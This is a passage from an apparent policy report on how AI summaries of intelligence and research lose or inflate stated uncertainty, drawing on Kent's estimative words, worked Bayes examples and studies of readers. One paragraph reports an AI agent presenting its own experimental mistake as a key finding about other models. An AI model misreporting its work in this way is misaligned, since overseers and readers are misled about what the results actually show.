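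Agencies could reduce these risks by recording the prompts and marking which parts of a product came from AI. ICD 505's rule that staff must be able to reject AI findings helps only if analysts have their own opinion to compare with the model's. Analysts could write down their explanations and probabilities before consulting the model. Agencies could then check how often AI changed an analyst's judgment and whether the change made it more accurate.

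## How stated doubt is lost between source, summary and reader

The chatbots in the New Hampshire study were weak at expressing uncertainty in their own assessments. In experiments, models also often fail to keep doubt that is already stated in the text they are summarizing, which should be an easier task. Doubt can also be lost later, when a reader takes a word like "possible" to mean something other than what the writer intended, or trusts a text more than its wording justifies because it reads smoothly.

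### Limits dropped from scientific findings

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original texts. The summaries came from ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek. The texts were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and, for some of the models, 100 full medical articles.

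The researchers looked for three changes that make a summary's claim broader than the original finding. A model may drop a number or a word such as "many", so that a result about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general. It may change "reduced" to "reduces", which extends the result beyond the people in the study. Or it may turn a finding into a recommendation. One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group, and a doctor who read only that summary would not know that the evidence covered 26 weeks.

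Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The summaries contained them more often:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Summaries from six of the ten models made significantly broader claims than the abstracts. Those from the Claude models did not, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of broad claims was 40 percent, twice that of the abstracts, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

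Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model in the table except Claude. Overall, it nearly doubled the odds, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 3.3 times. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant after being told not to, but did not test that explanation. They suggest that developers add a more specific instruction to report results in the past tense. An agency that tells its briefing tool to "be accurate" should check whether the instruction helps.

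The study also compared the AI summaries with ones that medical specialists had written of the same 100 articles for NEJM Journal Watch. The specialists' conclusions were not significantly broader than those in the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the specialists'. Broad conclusions were less than 4.85 times as common, because odds grow faster than probabilities. In the table, ChatGPT-4o's rise from 20 to 65 percent multiplies the probability by about three and the odds by more than seven. The specialists were writing for other specialists. University press officers, who have reasons to exaggerate, might have done no better than the models.

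A broad claim can still be hedged. Many of the AI summaries kept words such as "may" and "suggests", so a model could write that a drug "may help patients" when the source reported what happened to one group of patients. The reader is told that the finding is uncertain, but not which patients the evidence covers.

Readers without scientific training are the least likely to infer the limits that a summary leaves out. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed 18 research conclusions to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees. Each conclusion appeared in an unqualified version ("statins reduce the risk"), a past-tense version or a hedged version. Laypeople judged the unqualified claims more widely applicable and more credible than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated them higher still, although the researchers had expected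 laypeople to give the highest ratings. This could help explain why models use such claims so often in summaries. It also suggests that a model would be a poor judge of whether another model's summary is too broad.

### Certainty added by paraphrasing

In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), Belem, Wu and colleagues tested newer models and measured certainty directly. They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports and asked for a paraphrase, a newspaper version or a version for patients. In one case, a radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for an empty space behind the breastbone. One model, Qwen3, wrote that the disease was the cause. A doctor relying on that sentence might start treating the wrong illness.

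The models changed the level of certainty in 38 to 64 percent of their paraphrases of scientific findings. The figure reached 75 percent for newspaper versions, partly because some models adopted the style of science journalism, with phrases such as "Researchers have discovered". Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. If the errors came only from carelessness, increases and decreases should be about equally common.

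People also exaggerate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research in which this happened to about 30 percent of scientific findings covered in the media. That figure comes from different texts and a different measure, so it can't show whether people or models are worse.

The measurements are rough. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which of two sentences sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. Its judgments matched the average opinion of 129 people better than a typical individual's did, but the people agreed with each other only weakly. The judge may have favored the style of GPT-5.4 nano, the model with the least distortion, because both came from the same developer. The five models tested were mostly small, and the leading models of late 2026 could do better.

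Repeated paraphrasing made the medical texts sound more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20 percent of sentences after one paraphrase and 40 percent after five. The total would have reached 67 percent if each round had independently inflated a fifth of the sentences and no later round had lowered them again. In the scientific texts, most of the change happened in the first round. An agency that uses AI to shorten a report, then to merge it with others, and then to write a headline may therefore lose much of the doubt in the first step.

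The two studies' results differ on one remedy, which is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that a temperature of zero cut the odds of broad conclusions by 76 percent. Belem and colleagues found that always choosing the most probable word, which has the same effect, increased the distortion of certainty. Both results could be right, since breadth and certainty are different things, but then a setting that reduces broad conclusions may also distort certainty. In the study by Belem and colleagues, instructions to preserve certainty reduced the distortion but did not eliminate it.

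Doubt may be especially easy to lose when the source is spoken. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) examined shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos. Compression mostly removed conversational expressions of doubt, and any increase in formal ones was too small to make up for the loss. Much intelligence also begins as speech. If an informant signals doubt by hesitating, a summary that leaves out the hesitation may present a guess as something the informant was sure of.

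### Kent and the "serious possibility"

A summarizer who copies every probability word exactly can still mislead, because writers and readers attach different odds to the same word. Sherman Kent described how he discovered this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951 his office published an estimate that called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 percent. The official was startled, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds.

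Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Because they had approved the same phrase with different probabilities in mind, no paraphrase could have been accurate for all of them. "Probably" would have been right for a member who meant 80 percent but badly wrong for one who meant 20.

Kent and a colleague responded with a table of five probability terms, an ancestor of the scale in ICD 203:

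| Kent's term | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | About 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | About 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | About 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | About 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | About 5 points |

Sherman Kent wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and to ban phrases such as "distinctly possible". He knew that in ordinary speech the word usually means a low probability, perhaps below 40 or 20 percent. A model trained mostly on ordinary text is unlikely to interpret it in Kent's sense.

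Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the poets, thought the table gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully the analyst chose the word. Kent admitted this and wrote that he deplored it. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article by Wark, reported a survey that partly supports both sides. People largely agreed on what "probable" and some equivalents meant, but disagreed widely about other expressions.

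### Printing the percentages

An agency can avoid some of this confusion by printing the percentages next to the words. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested this in 24 countries with statements from the UN's climate panel, which has its own probability scale. They reported in 2014 that readers took the panel's terms to mean odds closer to 50 percent than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence included the numerical range.

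This result suggests that doubt can grow as well as disappear. A reader who takes "very likely" to mean 70 percent is less certain than the author, and may ignore a warning. Printed numbers help keep readers from being too certain or too doubtful. They also give a summarizer something definite to copy, although a model can drop a number as easily as a word.

A numerical probability does not show how good the evidence behind it is. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability of a judgment and letters for confidence in the source material. It dropped the experiment, according to the National Intelligence University paper released by ODNI, although some later products still gave odds in numbers. Kent's essay does not discuss confidence levels.

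### Words of doubt from language models

When a model adds "probably" to its own statement, the word may be a poor guide to how reliable the statement is. Researchers can measure a model's internal confidence, for example from the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews studies in which models' expressions of doubt did not reliably match this internal measure. Models can also use such words differently from how people expect.

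A reader may therefore be unable to tell where a "probably" in a briefing came from. An analyst may have chosen the word after weighing the evidence, or the model may have added it while writing, perhaps because similar sentences in its training data contained it. The analyst's "probably" may correspond to a percentage range in ICD 203, but the model's has no known percentage. McMahon's proposal to put a source's exact words in quotation marks would let the reader tell them apart.

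### Confidence from fluent and long text

A reader can also become too confident even if the wording stays the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but not the model's internal confidence. The questions came from school and professional subjects or from trivia quizzes, and the models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

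The models' internal confidence matched their accuracy much better than the participants' confidence did. On the multiple-choice questions, participants mostly erred by trusting the models too much. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Between a correct and an incorrect answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the correct one about 75 to 78 percent of the time. For participants' confidence, the figure was about 59 to 60 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. Much of the information in the models' internal confidence therefore did not reach participants through the text.

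Long explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. People picked out the correct answer 54 percent of the time with explanations of roughly 60 to 120 words, and 57 percent of the time when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words in all. The difference is not meaningful. People apparently took the extra text as a sign of competence, much as readers did with the standard format of the report on the Chinese ship.

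Participants trusted an answer least when the model wrote "I am not sure", more when it wrote "I am somewhat sure", and most when it wrote "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps were smaller. But on the multiple-choice questions, where participants also gave their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. Participants could better tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but didn't know enough to correct them. An official with the same problem could at least ask for the underlying documents.

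Some of the overconfidence may come from the study's design. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models answered only 50 to 63 percent correctly. People used to chatbots that do better on everyday questions would expect more. But the design cannot explain why participants were so bad at telling good answers from bad ones. The study also didn't test confident explanations from people, which might have fooled participants just as often. The models are now several generations old, but the reaction to length came from the readers, so newer models won't necessarily change it.

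### Guessing without the answer

The harm from such trust depends partly on how often a model gives an answer when it should decline for lack of knowledge. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with factual questions on many topics. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer.

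The rate varies widely among leading models. In October 2026 it was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). OpenAI's next release did worse, at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

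The 59 percent figure for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, not among all questions. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 percent of all questions correctly, got about 5 percent wrong and declined to answer the other 37 percent, so it was right in about 93 percent of the answers it gave. A model with the same knowledge that guessed at the 59 percent rate would be right in only about 70 percent of its answers, and a reader could rely on them far less.

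The test measures how models answer from memory, but a briefing tool usually works from documents. The figures therefore matter most when the documents lack the answer. If nobody knows which unit put up the tents at Karsk, a model that tends to guess may name one, and that sentence will look no different from the rest of the briefing.

Developers have had a reason to build models that guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that most tests reward correct answers without penalizing wrong ones, so a model gains by attempting every question. Human analysts have felt a similar pressure. Kent complained that they could not simply write that something was impossible to estimate, because their superiors would ask what they were paid for and might threaten to get the estimate from people who knew far less.

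### From an even chance to "is expected to"

Suppose analysts have assessed the tents at Karsk and two writers shorten the result in turn. The second sees only what the first wrote.

| Version | Text | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "There is a roughly even chance that the army will close the Karsk crossing this week. We have low confidence in this judgment because we have no source on the army's plans." | 45–55%, on thin evidence |
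| First paraphrase | "The army may well close the Karsk crossing this week." | No definite probability |
| Second paraphrase | "The army is expected to close the Karsk crossing this week." | About 63–87%, on Kent's scale |

The last range comes from Kent's suggestion that readers treat "we expect" like "probable". Neither writer invented anything about the army. The first cut a sentence about evidence and replaced a dull phrase with a livelier one. The second chose a common expression that is stronger and leaves out who expects it.

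A regional governor receives the second paraphrase. The region's fuel comes through the crossing, and the governor will order an emergency delivery by another route if a closure is more than 60 percent likely. That threshold makes sense if a needed delivery saves $2 million and an unneeded one wastes $3 million, because at 60 percent the expected gain and loss are both $1.2 million. The governor reads "is expected to" as a 75 percent chance, calculates an average gain of $750,000 and orders the fuel. At the analysts' estimate of 50 percent, the order loses $500,000 on average.

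The governor might also have waited a day for more information after reading the missing sentence about low confidence. That sentence identified a gap in what was known, which an official with contacts in the army might have been able to fill.

A leader with a threshold of 40 percent would have ordered the fuel after reading any accurate summary, so inflating the probability from 50 to 75 percent would not have changed the decision. This is one reason the problem is hard to notice. Most distorted sentences do no visible harm, and the harmful ones look the same. Readers would have to check the source to see that the summary had presented an even chance as a forecast.

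### When hedging makes a briefing useless

Leaders have good reason to dislike hedged briefings. If the governor reads that a closure "cannot be ruled out", that is true whether the probability is 2 percent or 90 percent. The wording protects the writer but doesn't help the governor decide. It breaks ICD 203's rule against avoiding difficult judgments, and so does a model that adds "may" to every sentence.

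Kent objected to evasive wording as much as to false precision. He criticized "apparently", "seems" and above all "reportedly", because analysts used them without saying what had given them the impression or how much weight it deserved. He also disliked doubled expressions such as "we believe it likely". If each part meant 75 percent, a literal reader would multiply them and get 56 percent. A summarizer who cuts "we believe" from that phrase helps the reader, since "likely" still expresses the probability, but the officials who cut "we judge" from the white paper on Iraq often left no sign of doubt.

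A hedge is useful if removing it would change the odds a reader infers or the reader's view of the evidence. "Roughly even chance" meets this test. It is also a difficult judgment to make, because it commits the analysts to a range that their record can later prove wrong. It takes no more space than "cannot be ruled out", and the nine-word answers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues also suggest that a short text can convey doubt at least as well as a long one.

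The rule against avoiding difficult judgments is risky when there is almost no evidence. An analyst who must always give odds may produce an unsupported number, and a model with the same instruction may guess more often. In such cases, Kent called an important event "possible", without odds, so that readers would at least prepare for it. His office once had to estimate how a country might divide a nuclear stockpile it did not yet have among weapons that did not yet exist. It printed a warning in red across the tables themselves, forbidding anyone to use them without the full cautionary text.

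Low probabilities need similar care. Kent noticed that a 30 percent chance of something dangerous is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" makes it sound harmless. A summary that then omitted the danger to save space would leave readers unaware of a serious risk.

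## What AI summaries leave out

A summary can preserve all the uncertainty expressed in its source and still mislead, because it has to leave out most of the source. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes on mock consultations between doctors and patients. The consultations averaged 110 sentences and the notes 29. Doctors who compared the two found that the average note was missing fewer than four sentences that belonged in it. Most of the other omitted material was presumably greetings, repetition and detail that the next doctor didn't need.

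A summary has omission bias when the material it leaves out mostly favors one side. If a writer cuts material more or less at random, the summary is less detailed but still tends to support the same conclusion as the source. Cutting mostly the evidence against one explanation can reverse the conclusion, even if everything in the summary is true.

### A false belief from true statements

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how large the effect can be. The rule is simplest when written in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the chance of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

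Suppose officials think there is a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that the army will close the crossing at Karsk. Five independent reports then arrive. Three describe events that are twice as likely if the army plans a closure than if it doesn't, so each doubles the odds. The other two describe events that are three times as likely if it doesn't, so each divides the odds by three.

| Report | Effect on the odds | Odds of a closure | Probability |
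|---|---|---|---|
| (Before any report) | | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| The army has ordered concrete barriers | Doubles them | 2 to 3 | 40% |
| Border guards have lost their weekend leave | Doubles them | 4 to 3 | 57% |
| Soldiers have surveyed the road | Doubles them | 8 to 3 | 73% |
| The customs office has hired extra staff for next week | Cuts them to a third | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| The unit at the crossing has brought pumps and boats | Cuts them to a third | 8 to 27 | 23% |

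Someone who reads all five reports ends up thinking a closure is about 23 percent likely, slightly below their starting estimate, while someone who reads a summary of the first three puts it at about 73 percent. Every sentence in that summary is true, so it would pass a check for faithfulness. The governor who orders emergency fuel when a closure is more than 60 percent likely would do so after reading the summary. At the true figure of 23 percent, that order loses about $1.9 million on average.

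The problem is which reports the summary omits, not how short it is. A summary with two of the supporting reports and one of the opposing ones would also omit two reports, but its reader would put the chance of a closure at 31 percent. Even with only one report from each side, the reader would end at 18 percent. Bias can also lead readers to underestimate a danger, since someone who saw only the two opposing reports would put the chance at 4 percent.

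These figures are correct only if the reports are independent. If the three supporting reports all repeat one truck driver's story, together they should double the odds only once, and the probability based on the full record is 7 percent.

Readers could correct for a one-sided summary if they knew how the writer chose the material, but a summary of three reports looks the same whether the writer had three or five to choose from.

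### Changes of tone in reviews and interviews

Nobody can work out these multipliers for every sentence of a real text, so researchers use cruder measures, such as whether a summary has the same tone as its source. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarize 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o mini, labeled each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the source's in 21.86 percent of cases.

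That rate does not show whether the changes leaned one way. Adding up the researchers' figures for each direction gives a better idea.

| Model | Reviews made more positive | Reviews made more negative | Interviews made more positive | Interviews made more negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 8.1% | 14.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 10.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 7.3% | 12.0% | 10.1% |
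| Phi-3 Mini | 10.7% | 23.8% | 16.4% | 9.8% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's summaries made about as many reviews sound better as worse. A single summary could give the wrong impression of a product, but over hundreds of summaries the errors would roughly cancel out. Phi-3 Mini made reviews sound worse more than twice as often as it made them sound better, which would mislead even someone who read hundreds of its summaries. Most changes were to or from neutral, and complete reversals never exceeded 4 percent.

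The labels are open to dispute. One reviewer praised a Samsung tablet's price, apps and speed, complained about its storage and battery, and returned it. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept most of the complaints but dropped the price and the speed. This counted as a change from neutral to negative, but since the reviewer returned the tablet, the original review may have been negative too.

The researchers also tested whether summaries favored the beginning of a text. They split each source into thirds and scored how close each third was in meaning to the summary. In 5.94 percent of cases, the summary was closer to the opening than to the middle by more than a set margin. Some of this may be harmless, because people often put their main point first, and a good summary would then resemble the opening. The researchers did not test human summaries the same way, so it is unclear how often those also favor the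 opening.

Both figures are higher in the published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025). Summaries changed the tone in 26.42 percent of cases and gave too much weight to the opening in 10.12 percent. The researchers added two models, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 27B, to the four in the first version, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, which also describes an effect on what readers said they would buy. All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

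Alessa and colleagues tried 18 remedies, and none worked in all cases. In the first version of the study, summarizing the beginning, middle and end separately made Llama 3 8B's review summaries resemble the whole text more closely, but raised the share of summaries that leaned toward the opening from 7.0 to 15.1 percent. Telling the model that it was an unbiased summarizer and should not omit any portion of the text raised that share to 22.9 percent. Peters and Chin-Yee saw a similar result when they told models to avoid inaccuracies.

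In the same test, making negative words less likely reduced changes of tone more than any other remedy, from 14.5 to 13.6 percent. An agency should not use this method for briefings, because it could make bad news sound milder than it is.

### Fair shares for conflicting opinions

A summary of many people's opinions seems fair if each side gets space in proportion to its numbers. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) tested whether five models do this when summarizing sets of 30 political tweets or eight product reviews. The two sides had equal numbers of texts in a third of the sets, and one side had three quarters of the texts in the rest.

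When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 55 to 58 percent of the results counted as unfair, depending on the model. GPT-4o was hardly better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Adding "be fair with your output" changed the rate by about two percentage points at most, and for one model it raised it.

Huang and colleagues proposed having the model first count how many texts were on each side. Used alone, counting slightly increased the share of unfair summaries for four of the five models. Combined with the instruction to be fair, it reduced the share for all five, but by no more than 1.5 points, so most of the unfairness on this measure remained. Some of their other measures improved more, and they conclude that counting helps, particularly with larger models and step-by-step reasoning.

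Giving each side space in proportion to its number of sources is reasonable for product reviews, where each customer's opinion counts equally, but it is a poor goal for intelligence. Three of the five reports about Karsk support a closure, so a proportional summary would give that side 60 percent of the space, even though the evidence as a whole makes a closure unlikely. The Energy Department's experts on Iraq's aluminum tubes likewise deserved more space than one agency's share.

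### Omissions and hallucinations in medical notes

Doctors can judge omissions more directly, because they know which missing facts would change a patient's treatment. Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with 25 consultations each and recruited 50 doctors to check the resulting 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with the transcript sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

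| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 191 | 1,712 |
| Rate | 1.47% of sentences in the notes | 3.45% of sentences in the transcripts |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them understates how common omissions were. The average note had nine times as many omissions as hallucinations. Major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one, even though, as the researchers stress, a hallucination was more likely to be major. A hospital that chose an AI tool by its hallucination rate alone would overlook three quarters of the major errors.

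More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and about a third concerned medical history, medication or family and social background. The study did not classify omissions by whether they made the patient seem more or less ill, so it measures how much the notes left out but not whether the omissions were biased. Such a bias would matter because doctors often learn most from what a patient does not have, and a note that leaves out "no fever" can make an infection seem more likely.

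Detailed instructions reduced omissions. In one comparison, researchers first told the model that every decision was "life or death" and that it must be 100 percent accurate. In a later prompt, they dropped those phrases and added specific rules, such as including all important negative findings and preserving quantities. Over 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. The researchers changed several things between the two prompts, so it is unclear which changes helped. In another series, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none.

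Dividing the work into two steps increased major omissions and hallucinations. When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from the list, it made 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations, compared with 24 and 4 with the single-step "life or death" prompt. Anything missing from the list could not reach the note. An agency that has one AI tool extract facts from reports and another write the briefing could lose material in the same way.

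The best results may be too optimistic, because the researchers refined their prompts on the same small set of consultations they used for testing. They also worked for Tortus AI, the company whose product used the early prompts. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, so current models may omit less.

### Comparison with human writers

Doctors leave things out too. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study in which notes written by people had about one error and four omissions each. The AI notes in their own study averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, though the two studies may have counted differently. In a more direct test, clinicians on their team wrote notes from the same kind of transcripts, with fewer omissions than the AI but slightly more hallucinations.

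Emergency doctors also write handoff notes, which tell the next team about a patient. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, reviewers rated physicians' notes higher than AI notes on every quality. The gap was smallest for completeness, where physicians' notes averaged 4.16 out of 5 and AI notes averaged 4.00. For correctness, the averages were 4.90 and 4.52. Of the completeness ratings for AI notes, 8 percent were 2 out of 5, compared with 2 percent for physicians' notes.

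Other comparisons favor AI. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites research in which AI summaries were as good as medical experts' in 45 percent of cases and better in 36 percent. It also cites a review of 30 studies, only two of which tested a model on data from institutions or patients not involved in its development. Reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47 to 61.6 percent, so one tool's results are a poor guide to another's.

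The evidence therefore does not show that AI generally omits more than people do.

### Position and repetition

The order of the sources is the best-supported cause of one-sided omission. The study of reviews and interviews could not separate the effect of position from that of importance, because the opening of a text may matter more than the rest. Ma (2025), in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, separated them by changing the order of the sources. Ma collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion, with one article for, one neutral and one against in each set, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for a neutral overview of each set in all six orders. The overviews tended to be closer in meaning to whichever article came first, regardless of its stance on abortion.

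Each article appeared in each position equally often, so the articles' content cannot explain the result. The effect was statistically significant but not necessarily large, and the experiment covered only one model and one subject. The effect still matters for briefings because document search tools often put the closest match to the request first. If an official asks for "signs that the army will close the crossing", reports of such signs may come first and have more influence on the summary. An agency could run the same request with the documents in different orders and check whether the main judgment changes.

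Repetition across sources is another plausible cause. A claim in five documents has more chances to reach the summary than a dissent in only one. But neither Ma nor Alessa and colleagues varied repetition. Huang and colleagues did vary the size of each side, but they averaged their main results over the balanced and unbalanced sets, so those results don't show whether models favored the majority.

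Favoring repeated claims would do harm if the claims all came from one source, as with Curveball, because the summary could then leave out doubts about that source.

### The user's wording, length limits and missing documents

The wording of a request affects how much a model omits, as the experiments on medical notes show. But those experiments compared neutral instructions and did not test leading questions. Alessa and colleagues cite research in which AI models reinforced users' existing opinions. A police officer who asks for evidence of violence by football fans might therefore get a summary with little about violence against the fans. To test this directly, researchers could give a model the same documents once with a neutral question and once with a leading one, then compare what it left out.

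Length limits force omissions but do not determine which side the omissions favor. Both medical prompts required "ultra-concise" notes, yet one produced 24 major omissions and the other 10, so short notes do not have to leave out as many important facts as the first prompt's did. People also cut the wrong material to save space, as with the smallpox caveat in the Iraq estimate.

Zhou, Wu and colleagues, in *What Matters to an LLM?*, asked models to summarize the same documents at several lengths and recorded how often each piece of information was kept. The models were consistent in what they kept, and their selections differed sharply from those of older summarization programs. Selections were more alike among models from the same family than among models of the same size. A second model by the same developer may therefore tend to leave out the same things.

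The search may also miss a relevant document. If it finds the three reports that support a closure but misses the other two, even a perfect summary of its results will leave the reader at 73 percent. The experiments on reviews, opinions and medical notes cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers gave the models all the material. A better model or more careful writing instructions will not recover a document that the search missed.

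### Picking out the key findings

Even when a model has all the relevant information, it has to recognize which facts matter, and the leading models of late 2026 still have trouble with this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tested six of them on its own staff's work, including planning research and analyzing data. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and in research tasks the models struggled to pick out the key findings.

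In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) described an earlier round of the tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models. Astra gave them too little room to write their answers, so 22 percent of the runs produced none. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An official who read only that result would blame the models for a mistake in the experiment. It would have been better to explain the cause of the failures or, failing that, to leave them out.

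In another task, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had to design a chart in Epoch's style. It included so much information that the main point was hard to see, while a human designer given the same task produced a simple chart. Intelligence briefings differ from research reports and charts, but all three require deciding what to leave out. An agency that tells its tool to include everything, to avoid omissions, may get briefings in which the one report that matters is easy to miss.

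## Experiments on people who read AI summaries

A one-sided or overconfident summary does harm only if readers believe or act on it. Several experiments have measured how readers respond, most of them using online volunteers who read about products or health. One tested military cadets, and a British project observed how senior officials responded to invented AI intelligence.

### Purchase decisions

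Alessa and colleagues added a test of readers to the published version of their study on how AI summaries change the tone of reviews. They recruited 70 people and chose examples in which the tone had changed drastically, for instance from negative to positive. According to UC San Diego, people who read the AI summaries said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases, compared with 52 percent for people who read the original reviews. ScienceBlog's *Chatbots Are Rewriting What You Think About the Products You Buy* adds that participants chose between two manufacturers of items such as kettles and water filters, and would pay 4.5 percent more for a product whose review the AI had made more positive. If participants had only two options, 52 percent is close to chance.

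The researchers write in their abstract that people were "32% more likely" to buy after reading an AI summary. The share who chose to buy actually rose from 52 to 84 percent, an increase of 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62 percent more likely. The university's article repeats the mistake, and ScienceBlog corrects it.

Such drastic changes are rare. In the first version of the study, Alessa and colleagues found that the four models turned a negative review into a positive summary in 1.4 to 2.2 percent of cases. If only those summaries affected purchases, the average effect over all summaries would be less than one percentage point. The experiment was also small, and a senior reviewer called it a pilot study. A person who rewrote a negative review as a positive one would presumably increase purchases too, so the result does not show that readers are more easily misled by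 AI than by people.

### Search results on health topics

In a larger experiment that measured opinions, Xu, Dash and colleagues (*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, 2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health topics. Some pages included an AI summary that stressed benefits, some included one that stressed harms, and the control group's pages had no summary. The table gives the difference from the control group in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers vary.

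| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the topic | 0.25 more favorable | 0.27 less favorable |
| Intention to act | 0.09 higher (not significant) | 0.21 lower |
| Support for related policies | 0.04 higher (not significant) | 0.23 lower |

A shift of 0.25 means that the typical reader of a summary of benefits was more favorable than about 60 percent of the control group. The effect is modest, but it came from a single paragraph on a page of other results. Only the summaries of harms significantly changed intentions and policy support. But the researchers found no significant difference when they compared the two kinds of summary directly, so the experiment does not establish that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

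People who generally trusted AI more tended to be more easily persuaded. People who knew little about a topic were more influenced by summaries of its benefits, but the researchers did not find the same pattern for summaries of its harms. Knowing a subject may therefore protect people less from an alarming summary than from a reassuring one.

The experiment did not include summaries that readers believed a person had written. Any one-sided paragraph might have had the same effect.

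### Reading the summary before the sources

Officials usually read the summary first and may never see the sources. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reading order matters. They asked 278 Americans to judge four Amazon products, including a camera and a dog leash, as purchases for a friend. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary or customer reviews, then the other, and rated the product after each step. The researchers had edited Amazon's real AI summaries to make positive and negative versions, for example by changing the camera's autofocus from "fast" to "slow".

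The AI summaries had more influence when participants read them before the reviews. The reviews had a similar influence in either order, and only the reviews could overturn a first impression. When the two conflicted, participants sided more with the reviews, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

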